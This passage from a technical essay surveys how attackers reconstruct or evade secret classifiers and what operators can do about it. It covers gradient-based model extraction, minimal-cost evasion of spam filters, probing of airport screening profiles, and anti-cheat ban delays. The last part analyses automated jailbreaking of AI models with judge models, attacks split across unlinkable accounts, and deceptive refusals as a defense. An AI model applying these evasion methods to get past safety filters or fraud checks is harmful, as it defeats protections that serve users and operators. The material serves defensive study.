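For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a logistic regression on images with 784 pixels. To find the weights, an attacker needs either 784 of the model's scores or one score and one gradient.

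Neural networks take more work, but gradients still save the attacker from having to measure the boundary's tilt. In the earlier filter with one hidden neuron, the gradient is (1, 1) while a is below 4 and (3, 1) above it. An attacker who sees both gradients knows that a neuron switches somewhere between the two inputs, and that the difference, (2, 0), is that neuron's contribution to the weights. The attacker can then use bisection to find the switching point at 4.

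Milli and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden neurons and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, because each gradient covers all the inputs. They assume that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden neurons than inputs.

They also tested a simpler method on larger networks, training a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its scores. This produced working approximations of the networks but did not recover them exactly.

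| Network | Queries with gradients | Queries with scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same design, color photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| Two larger networks, color photographs | about a tenth as many as with scores | |

The advantage shrank as the networks grew, from a factor of 1,000 for the logistic regression to about 10 for the largest network. These networks are small by current standards, so the experiments are weak evidence about what an attacker would gain against a very large model.

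Smoothing the explanations, a standard way of making saliency maps clearer, barely changed the number of queries the attacker needed. The researchers smoothed each gradient by averaging over many slightly altered copies of the image. Gradients had a greater advantage over scores when the attacker had no realistic images and sent random noise. With noise, ten gradients produced a copy of the digit network that was 84% accurate, compared with 71% for a copy made from 10,000 scores.

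### Rounded and partial reasons

The exact results assume complete, precise reasons, and many real reasons are neither. Rounding helps the bank a little. If it rounded every stated limit to the nearest 50, a limit of 612 would appear as 600, and the attacker's first probe would show only that it lay between 575 and 624, leaving about 50 candidates for each limit. But each later reply would still list the failed rules, so the attacker could bisect all ten ranges at once and finish after six more probes. The attack would take seven probes in total, compared with one when the limits are stated exactly and 100 with pass-or-fail answers alone.

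Rounding a counterfactual can mislead an attacker more when the change is small. Suppose the lender with the boundary 3x + 4y = 25 rounds its suggestions to whole numbers, and the attacker applies at (0, 1). The nearest passing application is (2.52, 4.36), which the lender rounds to (3, 4). The change then appears to be 3 in each feature, as if the weights were equal. From the accepted application (60, 81), the nearest rejection is also around (2.52, 4.36), which the lender would again round to (3, 4). The change is then 57 in x and 77 in y, a ratio of 1.35, close to the true 1.33. As with rounded scores, the attacker reduces the error by starting further from the boundary.

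Lenders may also leave features that customers can't change, such as age, out of their counterfactuals. Otto and colleagues don't cover this case, but the effect is easy to work out for a linear rule. A counterfactual that keeps age fixed reveals the relative weights of the other features but not the weight of age. If the attacker can submit a second application with a different age, the shift in the boundary reveals the missing weight, so each fixed feature requires one more answer. If the attacker can't vary the applicant's age, its weight stays hidden, but the attacker can still predict the verdict on every application they can make.

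### Counterfactuals that are not the nearest

Finding the nearest counterfactual can take a lot of computation, so many systems use a quicker method that returns a nearby one. An attacker who mistakes it for the nearest will get the wrong rule. If the lender answered (5, 5) instead of (3, 4), the attacker would infer that x and y have equal weight and must add up to at least 10. The attacker would then expect the lender to reject (2, 5), which actually passes with a total of 26.

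One more probe can expose this mistake. The nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary, so any point closer to the start must fail. The attacker tries (4.9, 4.9), which passes, and concludes that (5, 5) was not the nearest.

Even a poor counterfactual gives the attacker an accepted request, which is enough to start bisecting or to learn a checklist. If the classifier accepts only one combination in a million, any counterfactual ends the attacker's search for an accepted request.

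An attacker training a copy of the classifier can do better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones. Khouna and colleagues compared exact counterfactuals with ones from a popular approximate method, and the approximate ones usually produced better copies for the same number of queries. They suggest this was because the approximate counterfactuals were more varied, while the exact ones all lay close to the boundary. Exact counterfactuals gave the attacker an advantage only when the attack method was designed to use the fact that they were the nearest.

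### Reasons written after the decision

An explanation computed after the decision may name a feature that had little effect on the result. Research on unreliable teachers gives a rough idea of how much such errors hinder a learner.

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a method for learning m groups that makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes if k of the teacher's answers are faulty. With ten groups, the limit is 90 mistakes if no answers are faulty and 140 if five are. The limit still doesn't depend on the number of features.

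For some other rules, faulty answers cause proportionally more mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues show that a learner who would make at most ten mistakes with reliable reasons may make up to 65 if five answers are faulty, and that for some problems no method can guarantee fewer than 53. In these problems, the learner needs ten separate reasons to identify the rule, and any nine of them reveal nothing about it. The learner therefore can't tell that a series of reasons is useless until it has collected the whole series.

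An attacker is in a better position than this learner, who has to take the examples as they come. If the bank blames quantity 7 for a rejection, the attacker can lower quantity 7 to 1 and send the transfer again. If the transfer passes, the reason was correct. If it is rejected again, quantity 7 was not the only problem and may not have been a problem at all. The attacker needs about one extra probe for each unreliable reason of this kind, as long as the verdicts are true.

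## Getting one request accepted without learning the rule

An attacker who wants to send one particular transfer may not need to know the bank's rule. Suppose the attacker wants quantity 3 at 700, quantity 7 at 90 and the other eight quantities at 1, and the bank has rejected that transfer without a reason. The attacker bisects quantity 3 while holding quantity 7 at 1, then bisects quantity 7. This takes at most 17 probes, compared with 100 to recover all ten limits. The attacker can then send a transfer with 612 and 75, the closest the bank will allow, without learning the other eight limits.

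If the bank's rejection includes the nearest counterfactual, which is the most similar transfer the bank would have accepted, the attacker can send that transfer without making even the 17 probes.

### The cheapest accepted request

Getting something accepted is usually easy. A spammer could send a birthday greeting, but it wouldn't sell anything. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore measure how far an accepted request is from the one the attacker would ideally send. If the ideal request has feature values $x_i^*$, and changing feature i by one unit costs the attacker $c_i$, then sending x instead costs

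$$\text{cost}(x) = \sum_i c_i\,|x_i - x_i^*|$$

Removing the product's name would hurt a spammer more than removing most other words. In the bank example, if every unit counts as 1, the total for the accepted transfer is 88 + 15 = 103.

Lowd and Meek call the attacker's problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker starts with one accepted and one rejected request, can get a verdict on any other request, and must find an accepted request whose cost is the lowest possible or within a set factor of the lowest. Lowd and Meek count a type of classifier as vulnerable if the number of queries needed is polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

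The difficulty depends on the classifier and on which requests the attacker prefers. If every accepted request suits the attacker equally well, the attacker needs no probes, because they already have an accepted request. If the classifier accepts exactly two combinations of 20 yes-or-no attributes, and the attacker has the one that suits them less, they can find the other only by guessing.

### Linear rules

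For a linear rule whose features can take any value, the change with the smallest penalty always involves a single feature. The earlier filter rejects a message if 2a + 3b is at least 12. Suppose a spammer's ideal message has a at 6 and b at 3, for a total of 21. Lowering a carries a penalty of 1 per unit and takes 2 off the total. Lowering b carries a penalty of 2 per unit and takes 3 off the total, or 1.5 per unit of penalty. The spammer therefore does best by lowering only a, by just over 4.5, for a penalty of just over 4.5. Lowering a by 3 and b by 1 would also take 9 off the total, but with a penalty of 5.

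Lowd and Meek's attacker estimates the relative weights by bisecting to the boundary along each feature, much as in the earlier recovery of a linear rule, and then uses them to choose the best feature. The estimation step comes close to recovering the full rule.

With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, the attacker may be unable to work out the weights. Suppose a filter gives four words weights of 5, 7, 11 and 0.5, and rejects any message with a total above 12. The fourth word changes the result only in a message that contains the first two and not the third, where it raises the total from 12 to 12.5. If the filter instead rejected totals above 13, the fourth word would never change the result, because no combination of the other three adds up to 13. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a word ever affects the result is NP-hard.

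They also prove that the attacker can do without the answer. If every changed word costs the same, the attacker can always find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from an accepted message, treats it as the ideal spam plus a list of changes, and shortens the list in two ways:

1. Undo any change that the message can pass without.
2. Replace any two changes with one new change, if the message still passes.

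Suppose the spam is 6 points over the threshold and the attacker's current version passes because of three changes worth 2 points each. If another change is worth 6, the attacker can replace two of the three with it and then drop the third. If the best unused changes are worth 3 each, replacing two old changes with one of them removes only 5 points in total, so the attacker stays at three changes even though two of the 3-point changes would have been enough. The attacker can't get stuck at more than twice the minimum, because if a list less than half as long existed, its most helpful change would be worth more than the two least helpful changes in the current list, and replacing those two with it would have worked.

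### The spam experiment

Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which differ in how they set their weights. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled as spam or legitimate, and set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The simulated attacker didn't know most of them and worked from a list of ordinary English words, trying to get one spam message past the filter by changing as few words as possible. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, starting from one legitimate and one spam email each time.

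| Filter | Attacker's word list | Median words changed | Median probes | Most probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
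| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In more than half of the runs, the attacker's message needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one, and in no run did it need over 50% more. These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker couldn't find a single word that flipped the verdict, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Those runs failed because the experiment allowed changes only to the body of the email at that stage. A real spammer could also change the subject line or start from a different pair of messages.

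The probe counts are good evidence that an attacker can evade a filter without recovering its weights. The 9,000 verdicts in the last row carry at most 9,000 bits, or about a thirtieth of a bit per feature. That is too little information to reconstruct the weights, but it was enough to get the message through.

Nine thousand test messages is still a lot for disguising one email, and an operator might well notice them. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyze rather than to minimize the number of messages, and they point out that an attacker who knows something about spam could use far fewer. Their filters stayed fixed throughout, and they left open how useful an attacker's knowledge would be after the operator retrained the filter.

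### Searching in several directions at once

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that an attacker can get a request accepted without estimating the rule's weights, even if the rule isn't linear. Their method requires only that either the accepted or the rejected region be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Both regions are convex under a linear rule. The accepted region is also convex for a detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal behavior.

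The easier case is a convex rejected region that contains the attacker's ideal request. Suppose the attacker changes one feature at a time, up or down, each at the same cost C. With two features, these four requests form the corners of a diamond around the ideal one. If the classifier rejects all four, it also rejects everything inside the diamond because the region is convex, so no accepted request costs C or less. If it accepts any corner, the attacker has an accepted request at cost C. Either result narrows the range for the lowest cost of an accepted request, and the attacker can continue by bisecting on C.

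For example, suppose the ideal request has a and b both at 100. The classifier starts accepting if the attacker raises a by 40, lowers a by 90, raises b by 25 or lowers b by 60. The attacker knows only that the smallest change that works is between 4 and 256, and wants to get within 10% of it. The attacker first tries changes of 32, the geometric mean of 4 and 256. The classifier rejects both changes to a and accepts the increase in b. The attacker can now ignore a, because convexity guarantees that smaller changes to it would also fail. The search continues with b alone and ends with an increase of about 26.3 after 11 probes. Bisecting all four directions separately would have taken 24.

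With D features there are 2D directions, and the search takes at most 2DL probes, where L is the number of bisection steps:

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2 (1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

Here $C^-$ is the cost of the accepted request the attacker starts with, $C^+$ is a cost known to be too low, and ε is the excess cost the attacker will tolerate. With D = 50 features, a starting cost range of 1 to 1,024 and a tolerance of 10%, L is 7 and the limit is 700 probes. To guarantee success, any method needs at least D probes and at least L, so it needs at least 50 here.

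Nelson and colleagues also give a version that follows one direction for about √L steps before checking the others. It needs at most $L + (2\lceil\sqrt{L}\rceil + 1) \times 2D$ probes. At a tolerance of 10%, this limit is 707, which is no improvement, but at a tolerance of one part in a million, the limit falls from 2,300 to 1,123. For a linear rule, the number of probes also grows more slowly than with Lowd and Meek's method.

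These probes leave most of the boundary unexplored. In a longer version of the paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson and colleagues cite a proof that the number of probes needed to learn a general convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features. They explain that evasion can take fewer probes because only someone trying to recover the rule has to continue until the remaining candidate rules agree almost everywhere. An evader can stop after finding one accepted request that, under every remaining candidate, is nearly as close as an accepted request can be to the one the evader wanted to send, even if the candidates disagree about everything else.

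### When the search gets harder

If the accepted region is the convex one, checking corners may not work. The bank's accepted region is a box, which is convex, and the attacker's ideal transfer breaks two limits. Changing only one quantity leaves at least one limit broken, so the classifier rejects every corner, however large the change. In general, the accepted request closest to the ideal one may need small changes to many features at once. Nelson and colleagues handle this with a random walk through the accepted region, which they use to cut away the parts too far from the ideal request. The number of probes is still polynomial, but it grows with the fifth power of the number of features. For 50 features, that is about 312 million probes before constants and smaller factors. The bank's attacker needs only 17 because the limits don't interact.

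How the attacker measures distance from the ideal request can matter even more. If the rejected region is convex and distance is measured in a straight line, every method needs at least $\alpha^{(D-2)/2}$ probes in the worst case, where $D$ is the number of features, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\alpha = (1+\varepsilon)^2/((1+\varepsilon)^2-1)$. With 50 features, finding an accepted request at most 10% farther away than the nearest one can take at least $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ probes. For example, the rejected region could be a ball with one shallow slice cut off, and the attacker would have to find the slice. If the attacker will accept a request twice as far away as the nearest one, the lower bound falls to about 1,000 probes. These bounds are for the worst case among all convex rejected regions. If the rule is linear, the attacker can still estimate its weights and use them to calculate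 the nearest accepted request.

Nelson and colleagues don't expect attackers to be able to use their algorithms as they stand, because of unknown features, unreliable verdicts and probes that are hard to construct. They add that the search is conspicuous. All of its probes surround the request that the attacker wants to send, so an operator who looked at them together could guess that request.

### Carnival Booth

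Some attackers, such as someone testing stolen cards, can't edit their requests but can find out which ones go through. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, made an argument of this kind about airline passengers. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed a system called CAPS, which compared each passenger with a secret profile and gave them a score. By 2002, the passengers with the highest scores on each flight, along with a few chosen at random, could expect a more thorough search. The government kept the profile secret so that nobody could plan around it. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that a terrorist group could do so anyway. Their argument rests on six premises:

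1. The airport can search only a fixed share of passengers thoroughly, say 8%.
2. The profile selects most of them, say 6% of passengers, and chance selects the other 2%.
3. Passengers can tell when the airport has singled them out, because staff unpack their bags or question them.
4. A member of the group who flies with nothing illegal risks nothing by being searched.
5. A person's score stays much the same from one flight to the next.
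6. At least one member of the group has a low score.

If these all hold, the group doesn't need to learn how the airport chooses whom to search. It can send members on ordinary flights until it finds one whom the airport repeatedly does not search thoroughly. That member then has about a 2% chance of a thorough search, compared with 8% at an airport that chooses entirely at random.

To work out how much this matters, Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches 75% of attackers and ordinary screening catches 25%. Random selection then catches 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 92% = 29%. If the attacker is certain to escape the profile, CAPS catches 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 98% = 26%, so the secret profile makes the airport slightly less safe than having no profile.

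The gap is only three percentage points, and it applies only to attackers who probe. If the profile would flag half of the attackers who don't probe, CAPS would catch 51% of them by the same formula. CAPS would then still do better than random selection overall unless more than 88% of attackers had probed successfully. The argument is therefore strong against the claim that a secret profile stops an organized group, but it is a weaker case for abolishing profiles.

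No group can be certain of a member's score, so Chakrabarti and Strauss ran a simulation to see how many test flights it would need. They drew scores for terrorists and other passengers from bell curves and put 75 other passengers on each test flight. A moderately good profile gave terrorists an average score of 50 and everyone else 30, while a very good one gave averages of 70 and 20. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile and number of test flights. The two profiles produced similar results. CAPS did worse than random selection if the group required four flights in a row without a flag, and at six the scores no longer helped catch terrorists at all.

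That last result is less surprising given that the simulation counted only attacks by members who had already passed the required number of flights, and ignored how many others the group had to try first. On a given flight, a member would escape the moderate profile about 70% of the time and the very good one about one time in six. A better profile therefore doesn't stop a large group, but a small group may run out of members.

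### Objections to the argument

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, question whether a group has an unlimited number of members with independent scores. If intelligence services can connect the members, flagging one makes the others more likely to be flagged. Martonosi and Barnett also point out that the argument depends on scores staying constant between the test and the attack.

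Their most interesting objection is that probing can discourage an attacker. In their example, the profile has a 60% chance of flagging a lone attacker, who won't go ahead with less than a 25% chance of success. Ordinary screening catches 20% of attackers, a thorough search catches 85%, and the airport selects nobody at random. Without a test flight, the chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so the attack goes ahead. With a test flight, an attacker who is flagged gives up, because the chance of success is then only 15%. An attacker who isn't flagged goes ahead, so the overall chance of success falls to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

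This example works for one person, but adding a second member reverses it. If the two members' scores are independent, the profile has a 64% chance of missing at least one of them, and the group's overall chance of success rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for groups, but these would need different numbers or linked scores. The objection is best taken as showing that probing benefits attackers with many possible requests, because they can keep the one that passes. An attacker with only one possible request may just learn that it will fail.

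The September 11 attacks don't settle the matter. Both papers mention that the hijackers had made trial flights, and Martonosi and Barnett report that CAPS still flagged six of the 19. But the extra screening at the time wasn't meant to find the box cutters they carried, so the hijackers had little reason to avoid a flag.

### How much protection secrecy gives

Keeping parameters secret does force an attacker to probe. Lowd and Meek note that attackers who knew the exact parameters could find the accepted request closest to the one they want without sending anything. The protection from secrecy can therefore be measured by the number of probes it forces, which is 17 for one transfer at the bank and thousands of messages for the spam filters. Secrecy protects more if the operator can detect the probes, and hardly at all if each rejection comes with a counterfactual. An operator who estimates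 this protection from the number of probes needed to recover every parameter will usually overestimate it.

Secrecy also works better when probing is dangerous for the attacker. Chakrabarti and Strauss observe that a group can't safely test whether baggage screening would miss a bomb, because a failed test ends in an arrest. The group can test the profile without that risk. They recommend better screening for everyone and, if CAPS stays, hiding from passengers whether it has flagged them. A fraudster who tests a stolen card with a small purchase takes an intermediate risk, since the bank may cancel the card.

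Learning the full rule is still more useful to an attacker who plans to send many different requests. At the bank, each new combination of quantities requires another search, and searching five different pairs would reveal all ten limits anyway. The attacker could then design any transfer without another probe. A complete copy also lets the attacker test requests offline, where the operator can't see them, and adapt to new goals. If a spammer switches products, different words become hard to remove and the old disguised message may be useless, but the filter's weights stay the same. The attacker could also sell the copy or use it against other businesses that run the same filter.

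Retraining the classifier can make an attacker's knowledge out of date, whether the attacker has learned the rule or only found one accepted request. The accepted request that requires the least change is as fragile as a nearest counterfactual. The attacker can reduce this risk by changing the request more, so that it falls further inside the accepted region.

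## Making answers teach less: noise, delay, limits and false answers

An operator who can't stop people from probing can still make each probe less useful. The bank could get some verdicts wrong on purpose, send them late, limit how many one customer receives, or give false answers that are hard to check. These measures also make the service worse for honest customers, who use the same system.

### Flipping verdicts at random

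Suppose the bank reverses a random 10% of its verdicts. Each verdict then tells the attacker less, because it partly reflects the random flip, which has nothing to do with the limits. If the bank flips verdicts with probability p, one verdict carries at most

$$C = 1 - p\log_2\frac{1}{p} - (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits. The subtracted terms are the entropy of the flip, and C is the capacity of the answer. At 10% the flip has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 for the attacker. Finding the ten limits takes 100 bits, so the floor rises from 100 probes to about 190.

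| Verdicts flipped | Most bits per verdict | Floor for ten limits | Average probes with a known method, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 189 | 373 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 530 | 966 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 3,443 | 5,931 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

For the noisy rows, the last column uses a formula by Burnashev and Zigangirov, which *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) cites. It gives the attacker 99% confidence in each limit, or about 90% confidence that all ten are correct. Flipping more than half the verdicts would be self-defeating, because the attacker could read every verdict backwards. Reversing 90% of them would protect the bank no better than reversing 10%.

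This is a poor trade-off for the bank. When 10% of answers are false, the bank rejects one good transfer in ten, and the attacker needs roughly two to four times as many probes. The bank also accepts one bad transfer in ten, so an attacker who wants to get a single forbidden transfer through can keep resending it and will need ten tries on average.

The bank could avoid that last problem by flipping only acceptances. Random airport searches add this kind of one-sided noise. But a verdict can then carry up to 0.76 bits, the floor is only 132 probes, and the attacker can trust every acceptance. All the false verdicts are then rejections of transfers that should have passed.

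### Bisection with unreliable verdicts

A single false verdict ruins an ordinary bisection. If 10% of verdicts are flipped, the attacker has a 35% chance of getting ten true verdicts in a row, and about 1 chance in 38,000 of getting 100. The attacker can counter this by repeating each probe and taking the majority verdict. Sending each of the 100 probes nine times would take 900 probes and give a 91% chance of finding all ten limits.

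An attacker can do better by keeping a probability for every possible limit instead of ruling limits out for good. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes an early version by Horstein, who was studying how to send a number over an unreliable line. Each question splits the current probability in half. Suppose the attacker probes quantity 3 at 513 and the bank accepts. The verdict is 90% reliable, so the attacker assigns 90% probability to the limits from 513 up and 10% to the rest. The attacker next probes 741, where the probability is now evenly split, instead of 769 as in ordinary bisection.

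If the first verdict had been a false rejection, the true limit of 612 would have kept a small share of the probability. Most later verdicts would have raised that share until 612 became the most probable limit, so the attacker never has to work out which verdict was false.

Gretta and Price's own method refines this one. In their simulations with a billion candidates, it needed 2.3 times fewer answers than plain repetition. They also estimate that the better of two earlier algorithms, which in theory needs fewer answers than repetition, would do so in practice only with more than about $10^{10^{11}}$ candidates. An attacker who simply repeats each probe is therefore not at a great disadvantage.

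### Errors that repetition can't remove

These methods work because the bank draws a new random flip for each probe. The bank could instead set the flip once for each distinct transfer, for instance by computing it from the transfer's details and a secret key. Sending the same transfer again would then return the same false verdict. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) distinguishes this noise "without resampling" from ordinary independent noise.

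An attacker can't average away the error by repeating that exact transfer, but may be able to by repeating the test with small, irrelevant changes. For example, raising quantity 5 from 1 to 2 doesn't affect whether the transfer should pass, but it makes the transfer a new request with its own random error. Fixed errors protect the classifier better when every detail of a request matters, because the attacker then has no irrelevant details to change.

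The bank could close this gap by giving all similar transfers the same error, but that would amount to changing the rule. Customers making those transfers would always get the wrong verdict, and an attacker who found a range of false acceptances could use it indefinitely. A fixed error could also block a customer's rent payment every month, whereas a customer blocked by a fresh random flip could try again and would probably succeed.

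The effect is similar for trained models. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) notes that noisy answers force an attacker to send more queries or accept a less accurate copy. It also calls designing a good defense an open problem.

### Noise near the threshold

The bank can harm fewer customers by moving the limit between requests instead of flipping verdicts at random. Suppose it draws the limit on quantity 3 at random from 593 to 632 for each transfer. A transfer with quantity 3 at 100 always passes this test and one at 900 always fails, whereas random flips could give either the wrong verdict. If customers' values for quantity 3 were spread evenly from 1 to 1,024, about 1% of verdicts would differ from those under a fixed limit of 612.

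The attacker's first four probes, at 513, 769, 641 and 577, would get the same verdicts as they did without noise. The fifth, at 609, would pass only 60% of the time. Progress is slow from there, because near the middle of the range, raising quantity 3 by 1 changes the chance of passing by only 2.5 percentage points, and detecting a difference that small takes more than a thousand verdicts. Gretta and Price's method is designed for this situation, in which the chance of one answer changes steadily and the searcher wants to find where that chance crosses a target. They compare the task to finding the dose of a substance that kills half a population.

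But few attackers need the center of the range. An attacker who settles for 593 gives up 19 units and never fails this test again, and one who wants 625 can resend the transfer until it passes, which takes five tries on average. A moving threshold therefore hides the exact parameter well but protects much less against evasion.

Researchers have used a related defense for digital watermarks, which are hidden marks in images. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes watermark detectors that return arbitrary answers near the boundary, which misleads an attacker who is searching for it by bisection. According to the paper, this kind of randomness obstructs simple attacks but does not rule out successful ones.

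It also proposes adding noise only to answers about inputs that honest users never send. A second model is trained to recognize ordinary versions of an image, such as compressed or brightened copies, and the detector answers at random when an image looks like none of them. In tests on 50 images, the strange pictures that a leading attack relied on were easy to separate from ordinary ones. The bank could do something similar, since few customers send transfers with nine quantities at exactly 1. This seems the most promising use of noise because it affects customers so little. The method would be less effective against an attacker who starts from a normal transfer and makes small changes.

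### Delay and ban waves

Delaying a verdict doesn't reduce the information in it, but it slows bisection, because each probe depends on the previous verdict. If the bank released verdicts once a day, an attacker could search for all ten limits at the same time, using a separate transfer for each, and would finish on the tenth day after 100 probes.

The attacker can save time by sending more probes at once. Thirty-one transfers spread evenly over a range divide it into 32 parts, and 31 more the next day divide the part containing the limit into 32 again, which narrows the limit to 1/1,024 of the range. At that rate, 620 probes over two days would also find all ten limits. Finding them in one day would take 10,230. When answers are delayed, the attacker must choose between waiting and sending more probes, and waiting is risky if the bank changes its limits every week.

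Batching reveals even less, because the attacker can no longer tell which probe an answer belongs to. Suppose the bank lets an account send 20 transfers in a week, then closes it because of something in that activity. The attacker learns only that at least one of the 20 was at fault, as in group testing.

Online games have used delay and batching for years. The attackers are developers who sell cheating software, such as programs that aim for the player. The classifier is the game's anti-cheat system, and a rejection is a ban. In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Chavez, who works on anti-cheat at Riot Games, explains that Riot often detects a cheater at once but holds back the ban. If Riot banned immediately, a cheat developer could change one part of the cheat, open a new account, see whether the ban came, and repeat until they found what triggered it. The delay slows this down and keeps the detection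 method useful for longer. An earlier Riot Games post, */dev*, describes the aim as hiding signals from the developer behind "seemingly arbitrary bans".

Many developers also group their bans into waves. A reply on EA's forum gives the usual justification, that waves leave cheat developers with less time and information to react. Blizzard announced a wave that hit more than 10,000 accounts in its game Overwatch, and said that such waves typically follow new detection criteria. Between waves it was banning about a thousand accounts a week. It avoids announcing when it has deployed a fix, but acknowledges that a large wave usually makes this obvious. Cheat developers can therefore still learn from a wave that something they did in recent weeks has become detectable.

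The timing of a ban can also have nothing to do with secrecy, so an outsider who reads meaning into it can be misled. Embark Studios could detect some cheats in its game The Finals within minutes but collects more data first to avoid mistakes, according to PCGamesN's *As cheats improve, Arc Raiders dev Embark is fighting back*. Riot issued 35,000 bans in under 48 hours just after its anti-cheat team returned from summer break.

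The evidence that delay works comes mostly from the developers themselves. In */dev*, a review of Riot's new anti-cheat system for League of Legends, mirageofpenguins reports that cheaters now play fewer than 10 games before a ban instead of more than 45, and that most of the remaining delay is deliberate. The share of ranked games with a cheater fell below 1%. These figures show that Riot wants only a short delay, but not how much the delay helped, because Riot had replaced the whole system.

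Chavez admits that while bans are delayed, other players lose matches and ranking points to cheaters Riot has already identified, and says that Riot was working on a way to restore the points. Delays can also mislead people who are banned by mistake. Miller, in *The Social Implications of having a VAC Ban*, writes that she got a false ban from Valve's system the day after a faulty test version of Windows came out. She didn't know that Valve delays its bans, so she looked for the cause in the wrong place. Valve says in *I've been VAC banned* that it won't name the software it detected, because that would only help cheat developers, and that players can't appeal. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reports that Valve announced reversals of mistaken bans in both December 2025 and January 2026.

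Delay suits games because a game can postpone rejecting cheaters without making honest players wait, though the cheaters get to keep playing for a while. A bank that did the same would have to send suspicious transfers and close the accounts afterward, when the money would already be gone. If it instead held every transfer for a week, it would lose customers. An online shop can use delay more easily because it can accept an order and cancel it before anything ships.

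### Probe limits and separate accounts

A limit on requests reduces the number of answers an attacker can collect without changing the answers themselves. If a bank allowed 20 transfers a day from each account, the 100-probe search would take five days. The limit has to be high enough for the busiest honest customers, so it may still allow an efficient attacker plenty of probes.

Counting rejections is usually stricter, because most customers rarely see one. The earlier bisection for quantity 3 involved five rejections in ten probes. If the bank closed the account after the second rejection, the attacker would have to raise quantity 3 in smaller steps and could need 45 probes to find its limit. If the bank closed the account after the first, the attacker would have to raise quantity 3 by 1 each time and could need 1,023. But even the two-rejection rule would close the account of a customer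 who mistyped an amount twice.

An operator can also look for the cluster of queries that a search leaves near the threshold. Six of the ten probes in the same bisection were within 13 units of the limit, a range that would contain under 3% of ordinary transfers if customers' values were evenly spread. *Fraternal Twins* reports that watermark researchers had already used such clusters to detect attacks, and shows that the method also works against attempts to copy decision trees. Detection gets more reliable as the attacker gets closer to the exact threshold. But real customers often cluster near a threshold too, especially if they know about a daily limit and try to stay under it.

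All of these defenses depend on the operator recognizing that the probes come from one person. An attacker who splits the search among many accounts may make only one or two unremarkable requests from each. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when attackers of language model services can retry from accounts the operator can't link, monitoring can't stop them without also blocking too many honest users.

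Operators respond by linking accounts through something harder to replace, or by making new accounts expensive. Valve extends a ban to every account that shared the cheater's phone number at the time. Riot bans hardware as well as accounts, and it deleted 3.5 million automated accounts before anyone could sell them to cheaters. Linking also gets the wrong people banned, and Riot has had to lift bans on players who had borrowed or bought a computer that a cheater once used. PC Gamer's *Team Ricochet is combating cheaters in Call of Duty Black Ops 6* quotes a complaint that only normal players suffer from temporary restrictions, because hackers just open new accounts. That is surely an exaggeration, but a restriction does matter more to someone who values their account than to someone who planned to throw it away.

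### False answers

An operator can choose the false answers that most mislead an attacker, instead of making answers wrong at random. In June 2023, Call of Duty (2023) described decoy characters that only suspected cheaters could detect. Software that finds hidden opponents would find the decoys too, and the cheater couldn't be sure which were real. Later that year, Call of Duty (2023) explained that it sometimes weakens cheaters and keeps them in the game to learn more about their accounts and machines.

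*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) works out when this kind of deception should help. It considers programs that send an AI model many different prompts to try to get a harmful reply. A second model, the judge, picks out the replies that look like successes, and the attacker then checks up to K of those properly.

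The defender's filter misses a harmful reply with probability m. If a harmful reply gets through, the judge recognizes it with probability r. Soosahabi and Namsani take the worst case for the defender, in which the AI model would answer every prompt harmfully without the filter. They also assume that the judge always recognizes a refusal. If the filter refuses whatever it catches, and the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of success after N attempts is

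$$1 - (1 - mr)^N$$

With m at 5% and r at 97%, the chance that at least one attempt works is 39% after ten attempts and 99.3% after 100. As long as every attempt has some chance of working, that chance approaches 100% as attempts accumulate.

Now suppose the filter replaces refusals with replies that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful, and that the judge mistakes these for successes with probability f. A share s of the apparent successes is real:

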